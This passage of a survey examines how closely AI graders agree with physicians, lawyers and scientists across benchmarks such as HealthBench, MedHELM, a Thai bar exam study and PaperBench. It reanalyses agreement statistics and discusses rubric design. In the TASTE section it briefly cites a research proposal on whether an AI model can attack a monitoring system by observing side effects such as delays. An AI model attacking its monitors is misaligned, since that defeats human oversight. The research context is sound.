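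### Why physicians' verdicts vary

Borgohain and Mariathas used the physicians' verdicts from HealthBench's grader check to find out why physicians disagree. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Physicians gave different verdicts on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one reply judged on one criterion.

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model with one term for the physician and one for the criterion. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, the criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was residual. They interpret the residual as case-specific disagreement and inconsistency within each physician, and conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural.

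The residual includes differences between cases as well as disagreement among physicians, because the model has no term for the case. If one reply clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, that difference goes into the residual even when every physician agrees about both replies.

The disagreement rate can roughly separate the two. If "met" is coded as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance within a case is 0.5 when two physicians disagree and 0 when they agree. Physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases, so the average variance within a case is 0.225 × 0.5 = 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement of every kind makes up about 62% of it. Subtracting the 2.4% due to differences in physicians' severity leaves about 60% for disagreement about particular replies.

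| Source of variation | Borgohain and Mariathas | With the residual split |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's severity | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Differences between replies that physicians agree on | part of the 81.8% | about 22% |
| Disagreement about particular replies | part of the 81.8% | about 60% |

Disagreement is still the largest source of variance in the physicians' verdicts, but the verdicts carry more information about the replies than one would infer from a residual of 81.8%. Criteria and replies together account for about 38% of the variance, so the reliability of one physician's verdict is about 0.38. By the Spearman–Brown formula, it would take about seven physicians per case to reach a reliability of 0.80.

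The finding about severity holds up better. Some physicians are harsher than others, but the differences are small. Removing the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. By comparison, severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance among Sunkavalli's AI essay judges, which scored on long scales instead of yes-or-no criteria.

Borgohain and Mariathas also couldn't predict which cases physicians would disagree on. A model that used features such as reply length and the criterion's wording scored 0.58 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50. Medical specialty didn't help much either. A benchmark developer therefore can't easily send only the contested cases to extra physicians.

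### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Uncertainty in the conversation did make a clear difference. For 8,526 of the cases, HealthBench has labels from a separate group decision by physicians on whether the conversation involved uncertainty, and of what kind.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only uncertainty that medicine cannot resolve | 2,376 | 13.4% |
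| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Disagreement was about twice as common when the conversation lacked information, but no more common when the medicine was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that benchmark developers could reduce disagreement by adding the missing information.

Adding the missing details to conversations could plausibly reduce disagreement among physicians, but the comparison doesn't establish this because it did not adjust for the criterion being judged, which varies between conversations. When a parent writes only that a baby "feels hot", physicians may have to judge whether the reply asked for enough details, which is harder to agree on than whether it stated a fact. Two physicians who disagree about an unsettled treatment can still agree that a reply admitted the uncertainty. The type of uncertainty also explained only about 3% of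 the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain. Adding the details would also remove a test of how models respond without them, which matters because real patients often leave out important details.

It is unclear from the data how much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences of opinion. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians gave a verdict, so most disagreements are ties with no majority. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined slides with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If much of the disagreement in HealthBench is inconsistency of this kind, averaging verdicts from more physicians would produce a better standard for AI judges. But if it comes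 from settled differences of opinion, averaging would hide that physicians hold two defensible views.

Physicians also often disagree in other areas of medicine. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites ER-Reason, an emergency medicine benchmark in which physicians gave a final diagnosis the same score 52.6% of the time.

### How much better a grader could do

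Physicians disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can agree with them. That limit is considerably higher than GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709, although Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the score reflects the limit more than a weakness of the model.

A judge that always matched two physicians when they agreed would still have to contradict one of them when they disagreed. Two physicians disagree in 22.5% of cases, so the judge would differ from an individual physician's verdict in half of those, or about 11% of the time. With 77% of criteria met, that gives a macro F1 of about 0.84.

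GPT-4.1's score implies that it disagrees with an individual physician about 21% of the time, if it marks criteria as met as often as physicians do. On that assumption, it contradicts both physicians in about 12% of the cases where they agree, compared with about 15% for a third physician. The dissenting grader may be right in some of these cases, because two physicians can share a mistake or agree by luck. Still, a benchmark developer should not assume that GPT-4.1 is as good as a grader can get. Reporting its accuracy separately for cases where physicians agreed would show how much it could improve.

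### MedHELM's jury of three models

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a set of 35 medical benchmarks from Stanford, gives its AI graders much less detailed criteria than HealthBench does. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each rated every open-ended answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score was the average of the nine ratings. The criteria were generic, but the models could also consult a reference answer where one existed.

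Twenty clinicians rated 56 of the answers on the same three criteria, with at least two rating each answer. The jury's intraclass correlation with the clinicians was 0.47, compared with an average of 0.43 between clinicians. Bedi and colleagues concluded that the jury is a valid stand-in for clinician raters. The results also include two older automatic measures. ROUGE-L counts the word sequences that an answer shares with the reference answer, and BERTScore compares the two texts' meanings.

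| Texts | Jury | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Between clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 31 clinical notes | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 25 answers to health questions | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

BERTScore also scores slightly higher than the clinicians on the combined set (0.44 versus 0.43), but few people would let it replace a physician, because it measures similarity to a reference answer and cannot detect a dangerous dose. On clinical notes, the jury scored lower than both the clinicians and ROUGE-L.

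The sample is also too small to show whether these figures really differ. The 95% confidence interval for the jury's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so the jury could be much worse or much better than a clinician.

The comparison also favours the jury, for the same reason Nagl found in legal studies. Bedi and colleagues compared the jury with the average of the clinicians' scores, but the clinicians only with one another individually. If two clinicians agree at 0.43, a third compared with the average of the first two would reach about 0.50. In a like-for-like comparison, the jury's 0.47 would therefore probably be slightly below a clinician's score.

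Both coefficients, 0.47 and 0.43, also describe the average of two raters. For a single rater, they would be about 0.31 and 0.27. Borgohain and Mariathas compare the clinicians' 0.43 with their own 2.4% for HealthBench physicians, but the two numbers measure different things. The 2.4% is the share of variance due to differences in the physicians' severity, so a higher value would mean less agreement. The closest HealthBench counterpart to the 0.27 is the 38% reliability of a single verdict.

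Bedi and colleagues rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread before calculating agreement. This removes differences in how harshly raters score, which matter when deciding whether a chatbot is good enough to use. They acknowledge that they validated the jury on only two benchmarks, and suggest that instance rubrics could work better.

### Dietitians and psychologists

An earlier study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), was less favourable to AI judges. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to questions in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs without a rubric.

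| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Between experts | 75% | 72% |

Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4 did only a little better than chance. But the study used only 25 questions. If each question counts once, four percentage points is a single question, and the 95% confidence interval for 64% runs from about 45% to 80%. The sample is therefore too small to show that telling GPT-4 to act as an expert helped, or to establish reliably that GPT-4 agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another.

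The written explanations are more informative. Experts objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates and to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, which one psychologist called harmful. GPT-4 often missed such problems and repeated details from the answers instead. It also tended to judge more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts often preferred short answers that a worried client could follow. A clinician could have put both the objections and the preference for short answers in a rubric. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its mistakes may no longer be typical.

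### Generic criteria in Rwanda and Germany

Newer models still disagree with clinicians when they grade on generic criteria. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with Rwandan clinicians on about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers. Both groups scored the answers on a five-point scale using the same 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus and likelihood of harm. The AI judges also saw four examples of human scores.

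The researchers counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was very likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on four of the 11 criteria, GPT-5 on two and Gemini 2.5 Pro on one. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight criteria, and Gemini was more lenient on eight. The best jury met the standard on five, but the researchers had chosen its weights to fit the clinicians' scores. A jury with equal weights met it on one.

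Calibration could correct much of this difference in severity, but not all the failures. Nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians saw bias in some of the answers. Adjusting those judges' average scores would not show which answers the clinicians considered biased, because every answer would still have the same score.

Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench and suggest that its detailed yes-or-no criteria may explain why its grader did so well. That may be right, but the two studies tested different things. OpenAI used only the 34 shared criteria, not the case-specific ones, and measured whether GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians as much as they agreed with one another. A harsh judge could pass that test and fail the Rwandan one. The Rwandan reference scores were also a consensus, because the two clinicians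 who scored each answer discussed any difference of more than one point.

In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) studied what would change at a German university hospital if AI judges replaced the expert panel. They tested six models that a hospital can run on its own computers, because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies. One of the six, MedGemma, had been trained for medicine. For each type of task, they then compared the decisions of one judge that had done well with the experts' decisions.

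- On summaries of medical reports and nursing records, the judge gave a different rating from the experts 57.2% of the time.
- On pairs of discharge summaries, it changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons. The experts preferred the summary written by a person 84.6% of the time, and the judge did so 66.3% of the time.
- In letters to cancer patients, it missed 10% of the errors that experts had marked as major or critical, and it raised many false alarms.

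The first figure may be less serious than it sounds, because a single expert's rating would often differ from the panel's too. On the nursing summaries, most judges made errors no larger than those of the human raters. The direction of the errors is more worrying, because on the report summaries the judge rated accuracy an average of 0.66 points too high and succinctness 1.31 points too high. Since most errors went the same way, averaging over more summaries would not cancel them out.

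Pakull and colleagues also found that the judges' ratings departed most from the experts' when the experts were unanimous. This is partly because the measure penalizes any deviation more heavily when all the experts chose the same rating. In points, though, the judges' errors were slightly smaller on those texts.

### The wider literature

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found seven eligible studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Of the 134 studies, 90 used a judge from OpenAI, most often GPT-4o. Nearly all relied on prompting, and only six gave the judge outside material such as clinical guidelines to check answers against.

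The review describes agreement with human experts as moderate to strong, but varying greatly with the task. The jury in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reached a kappa of 0.81, while GPT-4.1's result on HealthBench implies about 0.42. One likely reason is that finding a fact in a summary is easier than deciding whether a reply handled uncertainty well. A hospital should therefore look for evidence from tasks like its own. Such evidence may be hard to find, since of the 54 studies on clinical decisions, 19 concerned diagnosis and screening, eight treatment, and five clinical safety and quality.

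## Law: agreement between AI judges and lawyers

Nagl's October 2026 survey lists 19 studies of automatic graders for open-ended legal answers, such as case solutions, memos and draft judgments. AI judges tended to agree with lawyers more when given material written for the task. The studies used different questions, models and human graders, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that material. A few studies of German and US exams test this effect directly by having one model grade the same answers with and without a rubric.

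### Judges with generic criteria

Some of the lowest agreement is on questions about contracts. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) gave an AI judge the question, the answer and the contract, but no reference answer or rubric, and used a general prompt to ask how correct the answer was. According to Nagl, the judge's scores correlated with those of legal experts at only 0.02 to 0.08.

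A low correlation was likely on this test because typically more than 90% of the answers were fully correct, so the few wrong ones had a large influence on the result. But LeMAJ, the team's own method, did better using the same model, also without a reference answer. Nagl lists its correlations as 0.26 on the team's own contracts and 0.70 on questions from LegalBench, a public benchmark. The researchers had added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers to the LegalBench set. The model could therefore find errors that it missed with the general prompt.

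LeMAJ has a language model split an answer into statements, label each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and list any important points the answer left out. In an example about payment terms, the answer made two correct, relevant statements and one irrelevant one, and it omitted the supplier's right to suspend services over late payment. Its correctness score was 2/2 = 1. Its relevance score was 0.67, because two of its three statements were relevant and it included two of the three points it needed.

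The researchers based the method on how four lawyers said they review answers. But the model still decides which omissions matter, and no lawyer has set how much each one should lower the score. Contract questions also suit the method unusually well because the judge can look up the answer in the contract, whereas an exam case comes with no such document.

Generic criteria may be enough for ranking AI systems, where errors on single texts can cancel out. Nagl reports that an AI judge using five general criteria for press releases about German court decisions ranked ten systems almost as experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

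### Judges with a reference answer

LEXam, a benchmark built from 340 Swiss law exams, gives its judge the professor's reference answer. Nagl reports that this judge passed the alternative annotator test, which assesses whether an AI could replace one member of a human panel. The test leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the judge's scores or that expert's scores are closer to the remaining experts' scores. The judge gets a small allowance for being cheaper, and it passes if it does well enough against at least half of the experts. LEXam's three experts had a quadratic weighted kappa of only 0.49 with one another, so agreeing with them as closely as they agree with each other is a modest standard for an exam.

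*BenGER*, which Nagl also led, used the same test on German case solutions. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had an expert's reference answer and ten general criteria, such as spotting the legal issues and applying the law to the facts. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each of 45 answers without knowing who wrote it.

On the 30 answers written by people, half of them with AI help, the judge's scores correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76. The judge was neither harsher nor more lenient than the reviewers overall, but its grades typically differed from their average by 2.7 points on the 18-point scale, where 4 is a pass. The reviewers' own highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by 5.2 points on average, so a fourth reviewer would probably have been about as far from the average as the judge was.

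Two of the six judges tested, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7, passed the replacement test on these answers. All six did worse on the 15 answers by AI systems. On those, GPT-5.4-mini failed against every reviewer, and its correlation with the reviewers' average was 0.64. This result matters more for benchmarks, which grade AI answers, but it is less certain. A judge must pass a significance test to win against a reviewer, and each reviewer had graded only about nine of the AI answers, so even a good judge could fail.

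Giving an AI judge a reference answer doesn't guarantee agreement with experts either. For summaries of Swiss court decisions, Nagl reports a correlation of 0.26 between experts and a judge that had a reference summary. ROUGE-L, a word-matching measure, correlated with the experts equally well.

### Judges with an instance rubric

In *PRBench*, Akyürek and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.60. With the same expert-written criteria, o4-mini had nearly the same kappa, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had only 0.535. AI judges can therefore differ in reliability even when they use the same good rubric. These figures combine law and finance, so agreement could be higher or lower for law alone.

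Legal Research Bench has 413 questions on US law, with yes-or-no criteria written by attorneys. Nagl reports that AI judges from three companies reached a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority verdict of three attorneys on 341 items. The attorneys' kappa with one another was 0.64.

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Chinese legal practice of what such criteria can add. A couple divorced on paper, went on living together and then disputed a lottery win. Without a rubric, an AI judge gave one answer 76.5 points out of 80 and assessed its account of joint property favourably. With the rubric, the score was 49. The answer had left out why the couple divorced and the legal article on dividing joint property. It had also argued only fraud, without considering whether one party had made a serious mistake. The researchers chose the example to illustrate their method,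 so it doesn't show how often a rubric makes this much difference.

Shi and colleagues also compared three AI judges with three legal experts on at least a tenth of the benchmark's questions. The table shows the correlations between the judges' scores and the experts'.

| Judge | Case analysis | Drafting documents | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
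| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

GPT-5.1 was narrowly the best judge of case analysis but by far the worst judge of consultations, where a good reply asks the client for missing facts. Some of that gap may be luck, since a difference of ten percentage points across 60 consultations is only six questions. The researchers then chose Gemini as their judge because it had agreed best with the experts, so its agreement figures are probably a little too high.

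### Comparing a judge with a panel

Many of these studies compare the judge with the average or majority of several people, but compare the people only with one another. This gives the judge the same advantage that MedHELM's jury had.

In *BenGER*, the reliability of one reviewer was 0.63 and that of the three-reviewer average was 0.84. The expected correlation between one more reviewer and that average is

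√(0.63 × 0.84) = 0.73

The judge's 0.76 looks much better than 0.63 but is close to 0.73. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's figure, calculated from 30 answers, is roughly 0.55 to 0.88, so the judge could be better or worse than another reviewer.

For Legal Research Bench, the calculation assumes that half of the criteria are truly met, that each attorney judges 90% of them correctly, and that the attorneys' errors are independent. Two attorneys would then agree on 82% of the criteria, which gives the reported kappa of 0.64. The majority of three attorneys would be right on 97.2% of the criteria. A fourth attorney would agree with that majority on 87.8%, for a kappa of 0.76.

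| | German case solutions (correlation) | US legal research (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| One human with another | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| AI judge with the panel | 0.76 | 0.71–0.73 |
| One more human with the panel (estimate) | 0.73 | 0.76 |

On these assumptions, a judge with a kappa of 0.72 is right on about 88% of items. This is slightly less often than an attorney, even though the judge's kappa is higher than the attorneys' 0.64. But the estimate of 0.76 could be too high. If the attorneys disagreed only on items so ambiguous that each vote was a coin toss, the majority would be no more consistent than a single vote, and a fourth attorney would also get 0.64. The summary figures therefore don't show whether the judges or the attorneys did better.

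Some legal benchmarks don't compare AI judges with human graders. *Magis-Bench* (2026) uses official rubrics from Brazilian exams for judicial candidates. Its four AI judges ranked 23 models almost identically, with a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nagl points out that the study compared the AI judges only with one another, so it can't reveal errors they share.

### A gap in the Thai bar exam's rules

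Disagreement among lawyers sometimes comes from a single missing rule. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam, in which five candidates each answered three questions on business law. Every grader received the question, the official grading regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's answer.

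Under the regulation, the score depends on both the final answer and the quality of the reasoning. A candidate with the right final answer gets 0 or 1 point if the reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if acceptable, 7 to 8 if good and 9 to 10 if very good.

The researchers first compared the examiners with three leading AI judges: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance and negative when it is worse than chance.

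| Answers | Agreement among examiners | Agreement among the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Questions 1 and 3 (10 answers) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Question 2 (5 answers) | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

Question 2 was about when a company is liable for its directors' dealings with outsiders. Three candidates reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule, Section 1023 of the Thai code, and omitted Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that was decisive in the reference answer. The regulation has no rule for such an omission. Examiner A scored the three answers as if the reasoning were unusable, while B and C gave much more credit.

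| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All three judges mentioned Section 1023/1 in every explanation. The reference answer showed them what was missing, so they had the legal knowledge they needed, but they had no set penalty for the omission.

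Of the full panel of 26 judges, 22 gave these three answers an average of at least 5 points, which the researchers count as agreeing with B and C. Three averaged between 4.5 and 5, and GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 2.33. It gave two of the answers 1 and 0.5 points, close to A's scores, but gave the third 5.5. No judge applied A's strict reading consistently, and larger or more expensive models came no closer to it.

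Some of these judges did not clearly side with the majority. Examiners B and C gave 6 to 8 points, but only 16 of the 26 judges had averages in that range. On the first answer, the three leading judges all rated the reasoning "acceptable", a middle category that no examiner had chosen.

The researchers also overstate agreement on the other 12 answers by calling it universal. The judges' averages on those answers ranged from about 4.7 to 7.4, compared with 5.5 to 6.25 for the examiners. The 0.75 figure for questions 1 and 3 applies only to the three leading judges. Some smaller models applied the regulation badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave all 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5 points. GPT-5.4 Mini put answers in the "good reasoning" category while explaining that their reasoning was wrong or incomplete.

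A benchmark developer who picks the judge closest to the examiners' average will usually get one that follows B and C, because they are two of the three examiners. A judge that applied A's reading perfectly would look inaccurate. The evidence is limited to three answers, one point of law and one dissenting examiner, so it can't show how common the strict reading is among Thai examiners. But one line in the rubric for question 2 would fix the problem, by stating how many points a candidate loses for omitting Section 1023/1. An examiner would have to choose the number, because the regulation allows either reading.

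Agreement among the three leading judges also fell, from 0.77 to 0.57 without the regulation and to 0.47 without the reference answer.

### High marks for failed judgments in Poland

An AI judge can disagree sharply with experts even when it has the official criteria and a correct solution. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Polish model Bielik on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The written part asks candidates to analyse a case, for up to 100 points. The official committee failed all three models' judgments, giving them 8 to 37 points. Nagl reports that an AI judge with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same judgments 85 to 90.

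The committee failed the judgments for cardinal errors, which are serious enough to fail an answer regardless of its other merits. Simply adding up points can hide such an error, for example when a German law student confuses a sale with the transfer of ownership.

The judge probably gave high marks either because it failed to detect the errors or because it detected them but had no instruction to fail the answer. A better model could help in the first case. In the second, the rubric needs a rule like the eight-point deduction for ibuprofen in the feverish baby example. Nagl notes that nobody has tested whether such a rule would have caught the errors.

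Calibrating the average would not solve the problem, because the judge's three scores were within five points of one another, while the committee's spanned 29.

Three answers are too few to estimate how often a judge makes this kind of mistake, and the models are no longer current. But Karp and colleagues argue that legal work has to be correct every time, not just on average, and a few disastrous grades can easily go unnoticed in a study that reports only a correlation.

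### Defensible alternative answers

Legal questions often have more than one acceptable answer. Suppose an exam asks whether a buyer can claim damages from a seller who replied to an offer by email with "Sounds good, let's go ahead" and then backed out. The reference answer treats the email as a binding acceptance and calculates the damages. A candidate argues, with good reasons, that both sides still meant to sign a written contract, so there was no contract and no damages are owed. An AI judge that compares this answer with the reference will mark the result as wrong and the damages section as missing.

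German law doesn't let examiners mark such an answer as wrong. As Nagl explains, exams that control entry to a profession limit the constitutional freedom to choose an occupation. In 1991 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that examiners must accept a solution if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently with weighty reasons. Otherwise, the state could keep people out of the profession for holding a view that a competent lawyer might hold. Examiners can still give fewer points for a weak argument in support of a defensible view.

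A related rule covers follow-on errors. If a candidate's later step is wrong only because an earlier step was wrong, the examiner must not penalize the same mistake twice. A new mistake in the later step still counts.

Grading rules differ between countries. US courts largely defer to professors' academic judgment. The Thai regulation gives at most 4 points out of 10 to a candidate whose final answer differs from the reference, however good the reasoning. A general-purpose AI judge can't tell from the answer alone which of these standards applies.

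Alternative answers also make it harder to allocate points in a rubric. Suppose the rubric for the email case gives 4 points for whether a contract exists and 6 for damages. A candidate who defensibly finds no contract never reaches damages and can score at most 4/10. If the damages section were removed from the total, the same candidate could get a perfect 4/4 for a much shorter answer. Nagl therefore recommends a separate list of criteria for each acceptable route, with weights that the examiner has to set based on equal performance instead of equal length.

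AI judges given a reference answer seem to have trouble with answers that reach a result by different reasoning. In *BenGER*, the judge disagreed with the reviewers mostly about such results and about presentation. It gave less credit than the reviewers did to answers that shared more text with the reference, so it was not simply rewarding similar wording.

An instance rubric can allow for several defensible answers if its author lists them or gives points for the argument regardless of the conclusion. Someone with legal knowledge must still assess any argument that the author didn't foresee. A judge with only generic criteria isn't tied to one solution, but it has to rely on its own knowledge to tell a defensible view from a mistake.

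Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader on defensible alternatives or follow-on errors, and proposes a test for each. For the first, a researcher would take a real answer, rewrite it to follow a defensible alternative route with equally good arguments, and check that it loses no marks. For the second, the researcher would change an early decision, keep the later steps consistent with it, and check that the score falls only as far as the examiner's rule allows. Agreement statistics can't replace these tests, because if unusual answers are rare, a judge could fail every one of them and still correlate well with lawyers.

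## Science: agreement between AI judges and researchers

Many scientific questions have a single right answer, so science graders see fewer defensible answers than law examiners do. But scientists also grade work that has no answer key. A chemist can check a student's result against a known value, but needs a list of good criteria to mark a long report. Deciding which of two research proposals to fund requires a sense of what is worth studying, which researchers rarely write down and often disagree about.

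### Errors in the answer key

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert up to a day. One was to calculate how fast axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into photons inside a solid. The natural answer is a formula, which physicists can write in many ways, so the researchers gave the agents specific values to put into it, including values for some irrelevant quantities, and compared the resulting numbers with the answer key. They decided against having an AI judge put each formula into standard notation and use an algebra program to compare it with the expert's, because the judge would add errors of its own.

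OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, solved 49 of the 50 problems. When the researchers asked the experts who had supplied the problems to review several other apparent mistakes by Astra, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers were right in all of these cases. The researchers also accepted additional answers to two questions that had not specified a convention.

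Errors in an answer key distort the assessment of an AI judge as well as the scores of the systems being graded. Suppose the key to 100 problems has ten errors, and a judge that makes no mistakes grades the answers without seeing the key. The table compares the judge's verdicts with grades based on the key for three systems of different strength, assuming that wrong answers never match the key.

| Correct answers | Answers that match the key | Judge's agreement with the key | Cohen's kappa |
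|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 95% | 0.90 |
| 90 | 81 | 91% | 0.64 |
| 98 | 88 | 90% | 0.26 |

For the strongest system, 12 answers differ from the key, and ten of them are right. A researcher who trusted the key would see a kappa of 0.26 and conclude that the judge was poor. A judge that copied the key, including its errors, would get a kappa of 1.

An answer key that was good enough for weak systems can therefore become useless for testing a judge once systems improve. It can also bias experiments on whether reference answers help judges. If the reference answer given to the judge also determines which verdicts are correct, verdicts that repeat the reference's mistakes count as correct, and the reference looks more helpful than it is.

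A benchmark developer can find many of these errors by asking an expert to recheck only the problems where a strong model's answer differs from the answer key. This check will miss any error that the model also makes.

### Grading research work against expert criteria

Most research does not end in a single number. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code and running the experiments. The papers' authors helped write the rubrics, which break the replications down into a total of 8,316 small requirements. A judge decides whether the agent has met each one.

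*PaperBench* chose a judge by comparing five OpenAI models' marks with human marks on partial replications of five papers. It picked o3-mini as the best value, with an F1 score of 0.83 at $66 per paper. That score corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66 if it weights "met" and "not met" equally and the judge marked about as many requirements as met as the people did. By the same conversion, GPT-4.1 reached about 0.42 on HealthBench. One likely reason for the difference is that *PaperBench*'s requirements are more specific.

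The F1 score doesn't show how often two researchers would have disagreed, so we can't tell from it whether o3-mini grades as well as a human. The replications may also have been unusually easy to judge, since the team made some of them by altering the original code, and an agent that writes its own code may make less familiar mistakes. In *BenGER*, the judge agreed with the reviewers less on answers by AI systems than on answers by people.

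*FrontierScience* (2026), also from OpenAI, includes research questions made with 45 scientists, ranging from doctoral candidates to professors. A benchmark comparison in *FrontierPhysics* (2026) lists 60 of these questions, 20 of them in physics. Each has a ten-point rubric, and *COMPOSITE-Stem* (2026) describes the criteria as independent and objectively assessable. The rubric lets a judge give credit for sound intermediate steps as well as the final result.

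A judge that grades individual criteria accurately can still be unreliable about whole answers. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, the pass mark is 7, and the judge gets each criterion right 90% of the time, with independent errors. An answer that deserves 7 points will then fail 42% of the time, and one that deserves 6 will pass 20% of the time. An answer that deserves all ten points will pass 99% of the time. Two benchmarks with equally accurate judges could therefore have very different error rates in their pass-or-fail results, depending on how many answers are close to the pass mark.

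Some scientific criteria may still need a scientist to apply them. The full title of *ProfBench* (2025) describes its rubrics as "requiring Professional Knowledge to Answer and Judge", whereas *PRBench* required every criterion to contain all the information needed to score it. A judge only has to find a number to apply a criterion such as "gives a yield of about 60%". But if the criterion is "proposes a plausible reaction mechanism", the judge has to rely on its own knowledge of chemistry, which brings back much of the problem the rubric was meant to solve.

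*ProfBench* contains 7,347 response-criterion pairs across 80 tasks, 20 each in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. Each task has about 92 pairs, but pairs from the same task are not independent evidence about a judge. In Zhu's science checklists, for example, a few lines caused many of the judge's errors. A judge's measured accuracy on 20 chemistry tasks could therefore change considerably with another 20. Such benchmarks tend to stay small because, as *ProfBench* explains, each task takes a long time and people such as physics PhDs with industry experience are hard to recruit.

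Newer benchmarks still rely on experts. *FrontierPhysics* has agents reconstruct whole research projects and grades them with both global and task-specific rubrics. For *ResearcherBench* (2025), which covers open questions in AI research, people trained in AI turned the main insights on each question into criteria. Its developers thought language models could not reliably write them directly.

### Choosing between research proposals

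*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI judges can predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. One proposal was to test whether an AI model can attack a monitoring system more effectively when it can observe side effects such as delays. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

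Researchers from different pairs agreed about as often as they would have by guessing, which would give 50%. They preferred the same proposal 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only when a researcher reported strong confidence after a discussion. Fewer than a fifth of the comparisons met that condition.

Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. A rubric could set the weights for importance and novelty, but graders would still have to predict whether an untried technique will work.

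The benchmark uses only the 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best of the 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. The others ranged down to about 41%, and none was clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

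The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably larger than these figures show. The models saw both proposals side by side, but the human estimate often combines scores from two researchers who each saw only one of them. On the 50 pairs where another researcher scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement.

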